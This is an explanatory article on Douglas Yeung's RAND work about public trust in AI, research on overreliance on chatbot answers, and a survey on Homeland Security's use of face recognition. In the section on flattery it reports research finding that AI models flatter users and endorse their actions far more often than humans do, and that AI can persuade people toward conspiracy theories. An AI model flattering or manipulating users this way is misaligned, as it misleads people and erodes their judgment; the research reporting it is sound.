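# Douglas Yeung on how people trust and use AI

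## Who Douglas Yeung is, and what it means to trust an AI system well

Douglas Yeung is a senior behavioral scientist at RAND, an American nonprofit that does policy research, much of it for government agencies. Yeung studies how people perceive and respond to technology, and as of 2024 was also on the faculty of the Pardee RAND Graduate School. AI is only one of Yeung's subjects. Rankless' *Douglas Yeung*, a machine-compiled profile, lists 36 papers, most often on public health policy (seven), education and integration in the military (six), and disaster management (four). In an early magazine piece, Yeung asked the makers of fitness trackers to measure other aspects of health and well-being too.

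Much of Yeung's writing about AI examines why people distrust the technology, or the companies and agencies behind it, and what those institutions could do about that. Other researchers have looked more closely at the opposite problem, in which people accept an AI system's wrong answers. Discussing the two problems together without confusing them requires some specific terms, most of which are older than chatbots.

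### Yeung's works on AI

The main works run from 2018 to 2024, and they differ a good deal in how much evidence stands behind them.

- October 2018, opinion essay. Yeung (2018), in *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, warned *Scientific American*'s readers about bias that someone puts into an AI system on purpose.
- May 2020, design report. Yeung, Balebako and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Technologies*, asked how to build systems that compare faces without invading privacy or treating groups unequally. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez Gaviria and Michael Chaykowsky were the other two authors. The report came out of an exploratory project at the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND operates. According to Biometric Update's *Protecting privacy, preventing bias in facial recognition essential, RAND study says*, the authors meant it to be of use to the Department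 of Homeland Security.
- March 2022, policy paper. Benjamin Boudreaux, Yeung and Rachel Steratore explained why public perception matters when Homeland Security adopts new technology. Boudreaux (2023) later cited the paper in a written statement to a House committee.
- June 2023, opinion essay. Yeung alone wrote *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023), which *USA Today* ran first and RAND republished a day later.
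- March 2024, survey. RAND's *Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence for Homeland Security* (2024) put questions about four government technologies to the American Life Panel, RAND's standing, nationally representative panel of US adults. Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate sponsored it. Boudreaux, Yeung and colleagues (2024), in *Public Perceptions of U.S. Government Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, summarized the results.
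- March 2024, opinion essay. Five days after the survey came out, Yeung and Boudreaux (2024), in *How Homeland Security can mitigate public fear of its use of AI*, drew on it for the *San Francisco Chronicle*. RAND carries the piece under the title *Americans Need to Know How the Government Will Use AI*.
- October 2024, essay collection. Slama, Lim and Yeung (2024), in *Leading with Artificial Intelligence*, gathered short pieces for civilian and military leaders on preparing a workforce for AI.

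The collection comes closest to the everyday use of AI at work. Its 43 contributors, including Gates, Huang and Yeung, cover topics ranging from chatbots in health care to pay for federal AI workers. One piece advises people who build workplace chatbots to keep responsibility with humans. Another lists lack of trust in AI systems among the reasons people in the Defense Department resist new technology. With so many contributors, neither point can be taken as Yeung's own view.

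RAND peer-reviews its research reports, including the face recognition report and the survey. The opinion essays are arguments. The survey is the best evidence on the list about what the public thinks, although the team wrote its questions in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. RAND (2025) returned to the subject in a February video discussion. Yeung appears to have published no study of overreliance, such as an experiment on whether people accept a chatbot's wrong answers or how often human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes, so evidence on those questions has to come from other researchers.

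### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, or on whoever runs it, when they could be let down. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output, such as accepting it or overriding it. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, but they can observe reliance directly. They often have someone answer a question alone, then show them the AI's answer and see whether they switch to it.

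People can rely on a system too much or too little. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley drew this distinction in 1997, when they wrote about the misuse and disuse of automation. Misuse is depending on automation so much that the operator stops monitoring it or lets it skew a decision. Disuse is neglecting automation, or switching it off, when it would have helped. They gave false alarms as a common cause of disuse, since operators learn to ignore a warning that has gone off for nothing too many times. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without enough thought for the people who have to work with the result.

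Misuse and disuse correspond roughly to what AI researchers now call overreliance and underreliance. Sunnie S. Y. Kim, who studies how people interact with AI, defines overreliance as relying on an inaccurate output, underreliance as failing to rely on an accurate one, and appropriate reliance as avoiding both. Kim points to the New York lawyers whose court filing cited cases that ChatGPT had made up, and to hospitals whose transcription software inserts things nobody said.

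*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025), a paper about large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots), defines overreliance differently, as relying on a language model beyond its capabilities. The two definitions usually agree, but not always. Suppose a chatbot gets nine legal citations in ten wrong, and a lawyer copies one without checking it, and it happens to be real. The lawyer overrelied by the capability definition but not by Kim's, because the citation was accurate. Conversely, a system that is right 99 times in 100 will occasionally mislead a sensible user, and Kim's definition, which judges each answer separately, counts that as overreliance. Experimenters tend to judge answer by answer because it requires only an answer key. Judging by capability requires a record of how the system does on that kind of task, which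 is hard to get for a chatbot that will talk about anything. It makes sense to use the word for both, so that overreliance means accepting a system's output where it is wrong or beyond the system's abilities.

Automation bias is often used to mean overreliance, but it is narrower. It is the tendency to favor a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgment, and is one of several causes of overreliance. A nurse who sees that a reading contradicts the patient's condition and follows the reading anyway shows automation bias. A student who copies a wrong answer about a subject they know nothing about has overrelied without showing automation bias, because they had no contrary judgment to give up. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which Kim quotes, calls for the people who oversee high-risk systems to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or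 over-relying" on their output. It is less clear whether awareness helps much. Microsoft (2024), in a document on reliance on generative AI, notes that policymakers and companies already count on human oversight to limit harm, but that overreliance makes it hard for users to spot and correct mistakes.

Trust and reliance often don't move together, so a survey can't reliably stand in for an experiment. A clerk may have a low opinion of a fraud-scoring program but still follow it because the employer requires it, or because checking each score would take an hour. Someone else may think a translation program is excellent but never use it, because they like translating or because they'll have to sign their name to the result. Two people with the same opinion of a system will also use it differently if only one of them thinks they can do better alone.

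People can also trust a system without trusting those who run it. A traveler might object to an airport camera because they believe it identifies faces correctly, and a better algorithm would do little to reduce that kind of distrust. Yeung and Boudreaux similarly observe of their survey that people may not care much how a technology works but want to know how the government will use it on them and on society.

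Most of the homeland security work is about trust in this second sense, and the practical worry is underreliance. RAND's *Public Perceptions of Emerging Technologies*, which describes a project on AI and 5G mobile networks, warns that public concern could delay or prevent the benefits of new tools for the department. This only loosely resembles disuse, because Parasuraman and Riley had in mind an operator who chooses whether to use the machine, and travelers do not operate an airport camera. If they distrust it, they can opt out where that is allowed or complain to Congress. Public opposition is also not necessarily a mistake, since a person can reject a use of face recognition because they object to surveillance, without misjudging its accuracy.

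### When trust fits the system

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on a given task. Someone with calibrated trust in a chatbot might trust it to correct a sentence's grammar but look up every reference it gives. Miscalibrated trust is too high or too low for the task, and it can swing from one to the other. According to Microsoft, users form lasting impressions of a generative AI system early, and a wrong impression can erode their trust over time until they abandon the product. People who expect too much of a system at first can therefore end up not using it.

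Suppose an AI system gets 80 out of 100 questions right, and a person working alone gets 70. Suppose also that the person has the same 70% chance of being right on every question, whether or not the AI is right.

A person who accepts all the AI's answers scores 80. A more selective person accepts 95% of its 80 right answers and 40% of its 20 wrong ones, and otherwise uses their own answer, which is correct 70% of the time. The right answers they accept give them 76 correct. Their own answers add 2.8 where they rejected four right answers, and 8.4 where they rejected 12 wrong ones. The total is 87.2, about seven more than the AI alone and 17 more than the person alone.

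This person still overrelies eight times and underrelies four times. They accept 84 answers in all, so we can compare them with someone who also accepts 84 answers but chooses them at random.

| How the person uses the AI | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0% | 0% | 70 |
| Accepts 84 answers at random | 84% | 84% | 78.4 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 80 |
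| Accepts 84 answers, choosing fairly well | 95% | 40% | 87.2 |
| Accepts every right answer and no wrong one | 100% | 0% | 94 |

Two people who rely on the AI the same amount end up almost nine points apart. A person who can't tell good answers from bad can move between 70 and 80 by relying more or less, but can't get past 80. Going higher requires telling them apart, so no single level of trust gets anyone to 87, though "the right level of trust," a phrase in the subtitle of MIT AgeLab's 2026 post *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, is a natural way to talk.

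If a person accepts a share *a* of the AI's right answers and a share *w* of its wrong ones, their expected score is 70 + 24*a* − 14*w*. Accepting a right answer in place of one's own gains 0.3 of a point on average, or 24 points over 80 questions. Accepting a wrong one loses 0.7 of a point on average, or 14 points over 20 questions.

A warning about AI errors can reduce overreliance and still lower a person's score. Suppose it makes the choosy person accept a quarter fewer right answers and a quarter fewer wrong ones. They then accept six wrong answers instead of eight, but their score falls from 87.2 to 82.9 because they also reject many more right answers. If they go on accepting 40% of the wrong answers, they need to accept at least 65% of the right ones to match someone who accepts everything. These scores treat every mistake as equally bad. Where accepting a wrong answer could put an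 innocent person in a police station and rejecting a right one wastes ten minutes, accepting two fewer wrong answers might be well worth the lower score.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption about the person's own accuracy. The questions the AI gets wrong may be hard for the person too. If the person still gets 70% right overall, but only 30% of the questions the AI misses and 80% of the ones it gets right, the same choosiness yields 82.8%, less than three points better than accepting every answer. The gain shrinks because the person often can't correct a wrong answer even when they spot it.

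## Why people believe AI answers and suspect AI's makers

Yeung's 2023 essay on AI conspiracy theories came out less than seven months after ChatGPT. It mostly discusses false stories people might believe about AI, but Yeung traces some of them to the same features that make AI's answers easy to believe.

### The argument of the essay

People have long explained new technology as magic or a plot. In the version that RAND republished, Yeung writes, for example, that people took medieval metalworkers for agents of the ruling class or the supernatural, and that people attacked British cell towers because they thought 5G spread COVID-19. He expects AI to attract similar stories.

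People believe AI answers partly because the answers come without explanations. Many systems find patterns in existing data, so they can predict what will happen but can't say why, and people supply their own stories. A chatbot also condenses a huge amount of material into something simple and delivers it in "a voice like our own," so people naturally assume it is correct. Yeung sees a similar appeal in conspiracy theories, which tie scattered facts into a neat story and spare believers the work of thinking critically.

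AI also comes from institutions that many people already suspect. Big technology companies, the military, the tax authorities and the police are obvious targets for conspiracy theories. Rival countries or companies could exploit that suspicion by spreading rumors tailored to what each group fears most. Yeung notes that Russia called mpox an American bioweapon and that China hinted that the US Army spread the coronavirus. He thinks conspiracy theories are unlikely to stop AI from changing society, but they could put people off useful applications and lead to violence.

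The essay therefore describes two errors, believing AI's answers too readily and trusting the institutions behind them too little. One person can make both, for instance by settling a family argument with a chatbot's answer while wrongly believing that the company behind it is listening through their phone. Nearly all of Yeung's advice concerns distrust of the institutions. Yeung offers no data for the claim that people assume AI's answers are correct, but other researchers have since tested it.

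### How often people accept wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the tempting wrong answer on about half the puzzles, confidently and with a short justification.

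People opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender," which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and letting it override your own thinking.

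The 80% figure leaves out the puzzles on which people never opened the chat. With those included, people followed the chatbot on roughly 42% of the puzzles it was set to get wrong. Some of them would have made the same mistake alone, since the chatbot gave the answer that comes to mind first, so the 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the damage. Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone failed to check it, because a person can check a wrong argument and still be persuaded by it. If right and wrong chatbot answers were equally common, people with a chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people without one.

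Shaw and Nave ran two more experiments. In one, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the other, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The table applies the acceptance rates from all three experiments to the earlier 100-question example, where the AI gets 80 right and the person alone gets 70.

| Conditions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score in the example |
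|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 81 |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 79 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | 76 |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 80 |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 84 |

Someone who accepts every answer scores 80, and the choosy person in the example scored 87. So without time pressure, pay or feedback, people who accept answers at these rates do about as well as if they accepted everything. The example's 70% accuracy for a person's own answers is also realistic here, since people who rejected a wrong answer across the three experiments solved the puzzle nearly three quarters of the time.

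Pay and feedback together helped people reject wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. A general warning about AI errors might not do the same. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from pay and how much from feedback. Feedback is also much harder to get outside a laboratory. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule, for example, may not learn for a year that the answer was wrong.

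AI can also lead people to give a wrong answer when they would otherwise have said "I don't know." Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that the chatbot nearly always got wrong, and let people decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct responses from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

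Paying people for right answers and fining them for wrong ones made them consult the chatbot somewhat less and answer more accurately, but they still rarely declined to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain the result because the advice was unreliable, but the participants may not have known that. Anyone who had found chatbots good at trivia had some reason to ask one, and several newer models did get most of the questions right. The experiments show what happens when people unknowingly ask a chatbot questions it can't answer reliably, but they don't measure how often that happens in ordinary use.

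### Flattery, tone and practice

Yeung thought that chatbots convince people partly because they sound human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on humanlike AI, likewise lists among the risks that people may overestimate what AI can do and misjudge how far to trust it. But a friendly tone may matter less than this suggests.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them too much. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or did not, written in either a warm, chatty tone or a neutral, machinelike one. People who read a supportive reply felt much more in the right, but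 the tone had no significant effect on their judgment. In another experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more, but replies attributed to AI swayed them just as much.

So people can be skeptical of AI and still let it influence them. This doesn't rule out Yeung's explanation, because Yeung was also referring to how simple and sensible the answers seem, and Cheng and colleagues varied only how warm the answers were. They also tested moral advice, which has no agreed correct answers.

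In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those with a flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those with an unflattering one, and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated their chatbot's competence and reliability 8% higher. But Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint, which has the same title, that they told the unflattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from people resenting the criticism.

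The team also found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. They ran those tests between March and August 2025, so the figure may not apply to the models people use now. The experiments covered only short exchanges, whereas flattery tends to get worse the longer people use a model, says Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Penn State, in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

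Even an accurate chatbot might weaken people's judgment if they stop practicing. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues at MIT (2025) had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people first judged some items alone, then discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. People were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot. But on the new items they judged alone afterward, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

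Rani and colleagues had removed the items that the chatbot misjudged, so people were right to agree with it and weren't overrelying on it in the usual sense. The evidence that they lost skill is also fairly weak. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could easily be chance. The drop after they used it could partly reflect tiredness, and no comparison group did the same task without AI.

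### Whether AI can explain itself

Yeung's claim that AI cannot explain its answers was too simple even in 2023. Yeung attributed the problem to AI models finding correlations rather than causes. But a credit score that adds up five weighted numbers also relies on correlations, and a bank can say exactly why a score is low. Large language models are hard to explain mainly because each answer depends on billions of learned numbers.

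Since then, chatbots that write out their reasoning step by step have become common. In late 2026, AI can clearly explain its answers in the sense of giving reasons for them, but it is much less clear that those reasons accurately describe how the model reached its answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns that people may mistake this displayed reasoning for genuine deliberation, when it is a useful but fallible output. Researchers can directly examine some of what happens inside a model, but they still can't fully explain how a large one arrives at an answer.

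For a user, it may matter more whether they can check the reasons. If a chatbot says the ball costs five cents because $0.05 and $1.05 make $1.10, anyone can confirm it, whatever went on inside the model. Reasons offer little protection if people don't check them. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the wrong answers came with reasons too, and people who opened the chat usually followed those answers. Every answer came with reasons, so we can't tell whether the reasons made the wrong ones more convincing.

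A chatbot that always gives reasons leaves less unexplained, so people have less room to invent conspiracy theories. But this probably won't reassure someone who distrusts the company, since they can distrust the reasons too.

### Answering false stories about AI

Yeung proposes giving the public true accounts of AI before conspiracy theories take hold. He says officials and developers should warn people when they encounter misinformation, retract it repeatedly and emphasize scientific agreement. They should also explain particular uses of AI, including what data they collect, who collects it and why. Yeung also suggests a broader "counternarrative" in which AI spreads to the public as personal computers did, and algorithms merely reflect what people want to see.

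There is good evidence that facts can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued against it, using the person's own reasons. The two experiments included 2,193 people in total. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points in the first and 14.6 in the second, while conversations about unrelated subjects, such as cats and dogs, lowered it by only 1.4. Most people still leaned toward their theory afterward, but in the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned toward it ended up leaning against it.

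Costello and colleagues then varied the conversation to see what made it work. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. Neither did presenting the exchange as a debate, although the experiment could have missed a modest effect. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, it used stories and metaphors, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. A single written message with facts had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

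This supports some of Yeung's advice more than the rest. Explaining what data a camera collects and who sees it gives people facts, while comparing AI to the personal computer mostly gives them another story. Even factual messages might work less well in a public campaign, which has to address everyone at once, because the AI wrote each message for a particular person. Emphasizing expert agreement also requires experts to agree, which they do about 5G and COVID-19 but not about how dangerous AI is or who will benefit from it.

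The two counternarratives are also not obviously true. Yeung wants to counter the idea that private entities control AI, but acknowledges in the same essay that big technology companies have developed most of it. The experiments on flattery suggest that an algorithm that shows people what they want to see isn't necessarily harmless.

In data that Costello and colleagues pooled from three experiments, conversations with AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 10.7 points even among people with fairly low trust in AI. That is encouraging for using AI to correct beliefs about AI, since the people who need correcting are likely to distrust it. But participants chose their own theories, so the experiments didn't test messages about AI or its makers. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) examines theories that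 are still developing, which is when Yeung wants officials to act.

The same technique can spread conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI changed beliefs substantially in both directions. People it had pushed toward a theory also reported more trust in AI than people it had talked out of one. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, which fits Yeung's advice to keep retracting misinformation. The experiments also support Yeung's worry about rivals who tailor their propaganda.

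They also illustrate the main objection to treating mistrust as a communication problem, which is that good messaging can raise trust in a system without making it more reliable. If people already accept most of a chatbot's wrong answers, more trust could lead them to accept even more. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

Yeung's brief answer to this is that developers should first try to make sure their tools don't cause "undue harms," and then tell the public clearly what they are doing. That order seems right, since an honest account of a safe tool gives people a reason to trust it. But Yeung doesn't say how much harm is undue, who should decide, or what developers should tell people about a tool that does cause undue harm.

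## What Americans told RAND about government use of AI

Asking the people AI might harm is one way to decide how much harm is undue. Boudreaux, Yeung and colleagues did some of this for Homeland Security in a survey about face recognition and three other technologies.

In *The Department of Homeland Security's Use of Emerging Technologies* (Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, 2022), Boudreaux, Yeung and Steratore argued that public opinion can help an agency identify a technology's risks and benefits while the agency is still deciding what to buy and how to use it. Ignoring the public can cause problems for both the technology and the staff who work with the public. The department had already learned this from the outcry over airport body scanners.

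### How the survey worked

The 2,841 respondents answered questions about face recognition, license plate readers, mobile phone location data, and risk assessment algorithms, which predict how likely an event is. For each technology, they gave their views on its benefits, its risks, and particular government uses. They also read a scenario in which someone used the technology and said how comfortable they were with it. The summary by Boudreaux and colleagues focuses on face recognition, which interested the department most.

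The exact date is unclear, but people most likely answered the survey in 2022 or early 2023, well before immigration agents began scanning faces with a phone app in 2025. Yeung and Boudreaux give the year as 2021, but they also write that federal approval took 15 months and that large language models had become prominent by the time it came. Federal agencies need clearance from the White House budget office before they survey the public. DHS first gave notice of the survey in May 2021, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's page *DHS 60-Day Notice and Request for Comments* (2021). A second notice, DHS's *Public Perceptions of Emerging Technology* (2021), invited comments until December 6 of that year. Fifteen months from the first notice is August 2022, and 15 months from the second is February 2023.

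### What people supported

Three quarters of respondents agreed that government use of face recognition has risks, and 66% agreed that it has benefits, so at least 41% agreed with both. Half thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and about 40% gave a neutral or ambiguous answer, which leaves about one in ten who disagreed.

Trust was much lower. Only 29% trusted the department's use of face recognition, and under 25% trusted the government's use of it. At least a quarter of respondents therefore thought the benefits outweighed the risks but didn't say they trusted the government with the technology. Men, younger adults and users of niche social media sites were slightly less trusting.

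Support varied enormously from one use to another. Boudreaux and colleagues asked about 14 uses, including the ten below.

| Use of face recognition | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify an adult victim of a crime | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Identify a crime suspect | 79% | 6% | 15% |
| Screen large public events for suspected terrorists | 61% | 15% | 24% |
| Identify airport travelers | 53% | 17% | 30% |
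| Identify suspected violators of immigration law | 42% | 30% | 28% |
| Identify people at voting locations | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| Identify people at protests | 33% | 39% | 28% |
| Identify people in public spaces such as parks or stadiums | 33% | 38% | 30% |
| Determine whether someone is telling the truth | 29% | 37% | 35% |
| Determine whether someone seems likely to commit a crime | 23% | 47% | 30% |

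Opponents outnumbered supporters only for the last five. True support may be somewhat lower, because the question began with the statement that the government might use face recognition "to safeguard the American people." That wording probably affected the overall level of support more than the order of the uses.

People also wanted a lot from the government in return. Some 93% called security important, and about as many said the same of accuracy, compared with 75% for speed and 66% for convenience. Large majorities wanted special training for users (89%), secure storage of images (86%), court orders for certain uses (82%) and regular audits (72%). The least popular requirement was letting people opt out, at 60%. The order is more informative than the percentages, because it is easy to call something important on a questionnaire.

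### Whether the use matters more than the technology

Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that public support depends more on how a technology is used than on which technology it is. Support for face recognition differed by 59 percentage points between its most and least popular uses, while people gave similar answers about all four technologies.

Support depended on the purpose. Some 61% of people supported screening large public events for suspected terrorists, but only 33% supported identifying people in places like parks and stadiums. The same cameras at a football game could do both, so an agency can make a system sound more popular by describing it differently, and support for one description doesn't show support for everything the system does.

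The evidence that the technology matters less is weaker. People answered questions about all four technologies in a survey that the department expected to take 12 minutes, so some may have repeated their earlier answers without thinking much about each technology. The two least popular uses, judging honesty and judging criminal intent, also aren't face recognition in the usual sense, because they don't require matching a face to an identity. People may have opposed these uses because they doubted that software could make such judgments, which would be an objection to the technology.

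### The advice to Homeland Security

The team recommended that the department talk to undecided people before deploying a technology, and take more care with uses people opposed. It also advised the department to concentrate on applications and safeguards, and to rely on government data such as criminal records, which respondents preferred to social media or commercial data. The team said the department should consider public concerns throughout development and purchasing, and keep measuring public opinion.

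In their *San Francisco Chronicle* essay, Yeung and Boudreaux call the undecided respondents "swing" Americans, whom the government could persuade either way. They argue that explaining how and why agencies use a technology could win some of these people's trust, and that safeguards would also help if the department applied them consistently. For example, face scans at airport security were already optional, but some travelers, including a US senator, said nobody had told them so. Yeung and Boudreaux also argue that the government's slowness can be an asset, because it leaves time to understand a technology's risks and hear from the communities it affects most.

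The survey doesn't show whether undecided people can be persuaded, though many plausibly can. Someone who neither agrees nor disagrees may never have thought about face recognition, or may have thought about it carefully and found good arguments on both sides. To find out how open they are, researchers would need to give them new information and ask again. Persuading them that the benefits outweigh the risks might not make them trust the government, since many people who already believed this didn't report trusting it.

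### Objections to the survey

Critics objected to the survey before anyone had answered it. In its notice, DHS said that understanding public perceptions, and designing technology in response to them, was critical to "gaining public support" for its use of AI. The American Civil Liberties Union replied in a comment that the problem with face recognition was the harm it does, including false arrests and pervasive surveillance (ACLU, 2021). It argued that DHS already had plenty of evidence of that harm and should stop expanding the technology instead of gathering "self-justifying survey data."

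Kathleen Deloughery, the Department of Homeland Security's program manager for the research, said a successful deployment requires understanding how the public sees the risks and benefits. She said designers would take the answers into account, especially on privacy and civil liberties. Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future, a group that wants to ban face recognition, doubted that the department cared much whether people supported the technology. Both spoke to Nextgov, a government technology news site, for *DHS Researching Public Perception of Facial Recognition and AI Use* (2021).

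The sponsor's interest seems to have shaped the project. The recommendations are about how to use AI in ways the public will accept, with no serious discussion of giving up face recognition. But RAND published the low trust figures, and the team told the department to take greater care with the uses people disliked.

Public comfort with a system also isn't evidence that it is accurate or lawful. Most people could support using face recognition to find crime suspects even if it often picked out the wrong person, and majority support doesn't settle what the Constitution allows. Boudreaux (2023) partly answers this objection in *Ensuring That Government Use of Technology Serves the Public*, where he told Congress that values such as privacy, civil liberties and nondiscrimination must apply to new technology even when it helps an agency do its job. On this view, public opinion is one check among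 several. The survey respondents seem to have agreed, since most wanted accuracy, audits and court orders.

People may also act differently from how they answer a survey. RAND's respondents felt much the same about license plate readers and face recognition. But in *Americans are tearing down surveillance cameras. Why not at the airport?* (Elliott, 2026), a travel columnist describes a public revolt that led Flock Safety, which sells plate-reading cameras, to rewrite its privacy rules, while face scanning at airports kept expanding. Travelers may mind airport scans less, or they may not want to argue with an officer when they have a plane to catch. Boudreaux recommends adding focus groups and community partnerships to surveys, which could help explain such differences, but it would be more direct to observe how many travelers decline a scan when they know they can.

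### Polls since then

Newer polls suggest that Americans have become slightly more comfortable with face recognition but still worry a lot about surveillance. Morning Consult (2025) found that voters' support for the use of face recognition software rose from 42% in 2019 to 48% in August 2025, though the question didn't distinguish between uses. Morning Consult's *Voters Slightly More Likely to Oppose Government's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) found that 39% supported requiring people to verify their identity with face recognition for online government accounts, and 45% opposed it.

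Giovanni Rocco of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, reports that 76% of Americans in its poll were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance of citizens. Military uses also worry people. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted in February for a technology policy think tank, 79% of respondents said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force. Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to say so.

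None of these polls repeats RAND's questions, so they can't show whether trust in Homeland Security has risen or fallen. But they fit RAND's finding that people can support some uses of a technology while worrying about what the government will do with it.

### What the department does now

In September 2023, the department issued a directive on face recognition that set up a process for approving new systems. The directive also said a match could not be the "sole basis" for enforcement action, as quoted in a letter from a coalition of privacy and civil rights groups (EPIC, 2025). The directive was still on the department's website on February 14, 2025, but disappeared soon afterward, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

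Officials described the removal as routine website maintenance, Biometric Update reported. But they didn't tell the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, whether the directive still applied. The board recommended restoring it or issuing a similar one. Illinois and Chicago have since alleged in a lawsuit that the department rescinded it.

In spring 2025, the department launched Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration agents identify people by pointing a phone at them. By one estimate, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used it more than 100,000 times by early 2026, according to Wired's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*. Wired also reported that the app was not built to identify people reliably on the street, and that the department approved it only after abandoning its own privacy rules. Agents have used it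 on American protesters as well as suspected immigrants, and it draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

People can't refuse a Mobile Fortify scan, according to an internal document that 404 Media obtained. Travelers can still opt out of face scans at Transportation Security Administration (TSA) airport checkpoints, almost certainly without serious repercussions, according to Miller's *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* (2026). But the federal watchdog found that TSA doesn't clearly tell them they can opt out, according to The BL:UF's *TSA's Face Scan Is Optional* (2026). Yeung and Boudreaux had raised the same problem a year before the watchdog did.

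The table compares three safeguards with how many people called them important in RAND's survey.

| Safeguard | Called it important | At airports | With Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how the government will use face recognition | 88% | TSA doesn't clearly tell travelers that scans are optional | The department would not "confirm or deny" its methods |
| Destroy images when no longer needed | 79% | On international trips, border officials delete citizens' photos within 12 hours but keep noncitizens' face data for up to 75 years | The department keeps photos for 15 years, including those of citizens |
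| Let people opt out | 60% | Yes, at domestic security checkpoints | No |

The safeguard that has lasted best at airports is the one the fewest respondents called important, so the department probably did not choose its safeguards based on the survey.

Public support for the face recognition app Mobile Fortify would depend on how you describe it. In RAND's survey, more people supported than opposed using face recognition to identify suspected violators of immigration law, but more opposed than supported using it on protesters or people in public spaces. The app is used for all three. The survey didn't ask about agents treating a match as proof of someone's immigration status, which EPIC and its allies say ICE has done.

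The department is also extending the technology to more people. *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (Liang, 2026) describes new airport gates that check travelers' faces. 404 Media reported a plan to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks immigration status from a face (Cox, 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). Some local police already have access to such an app (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*).

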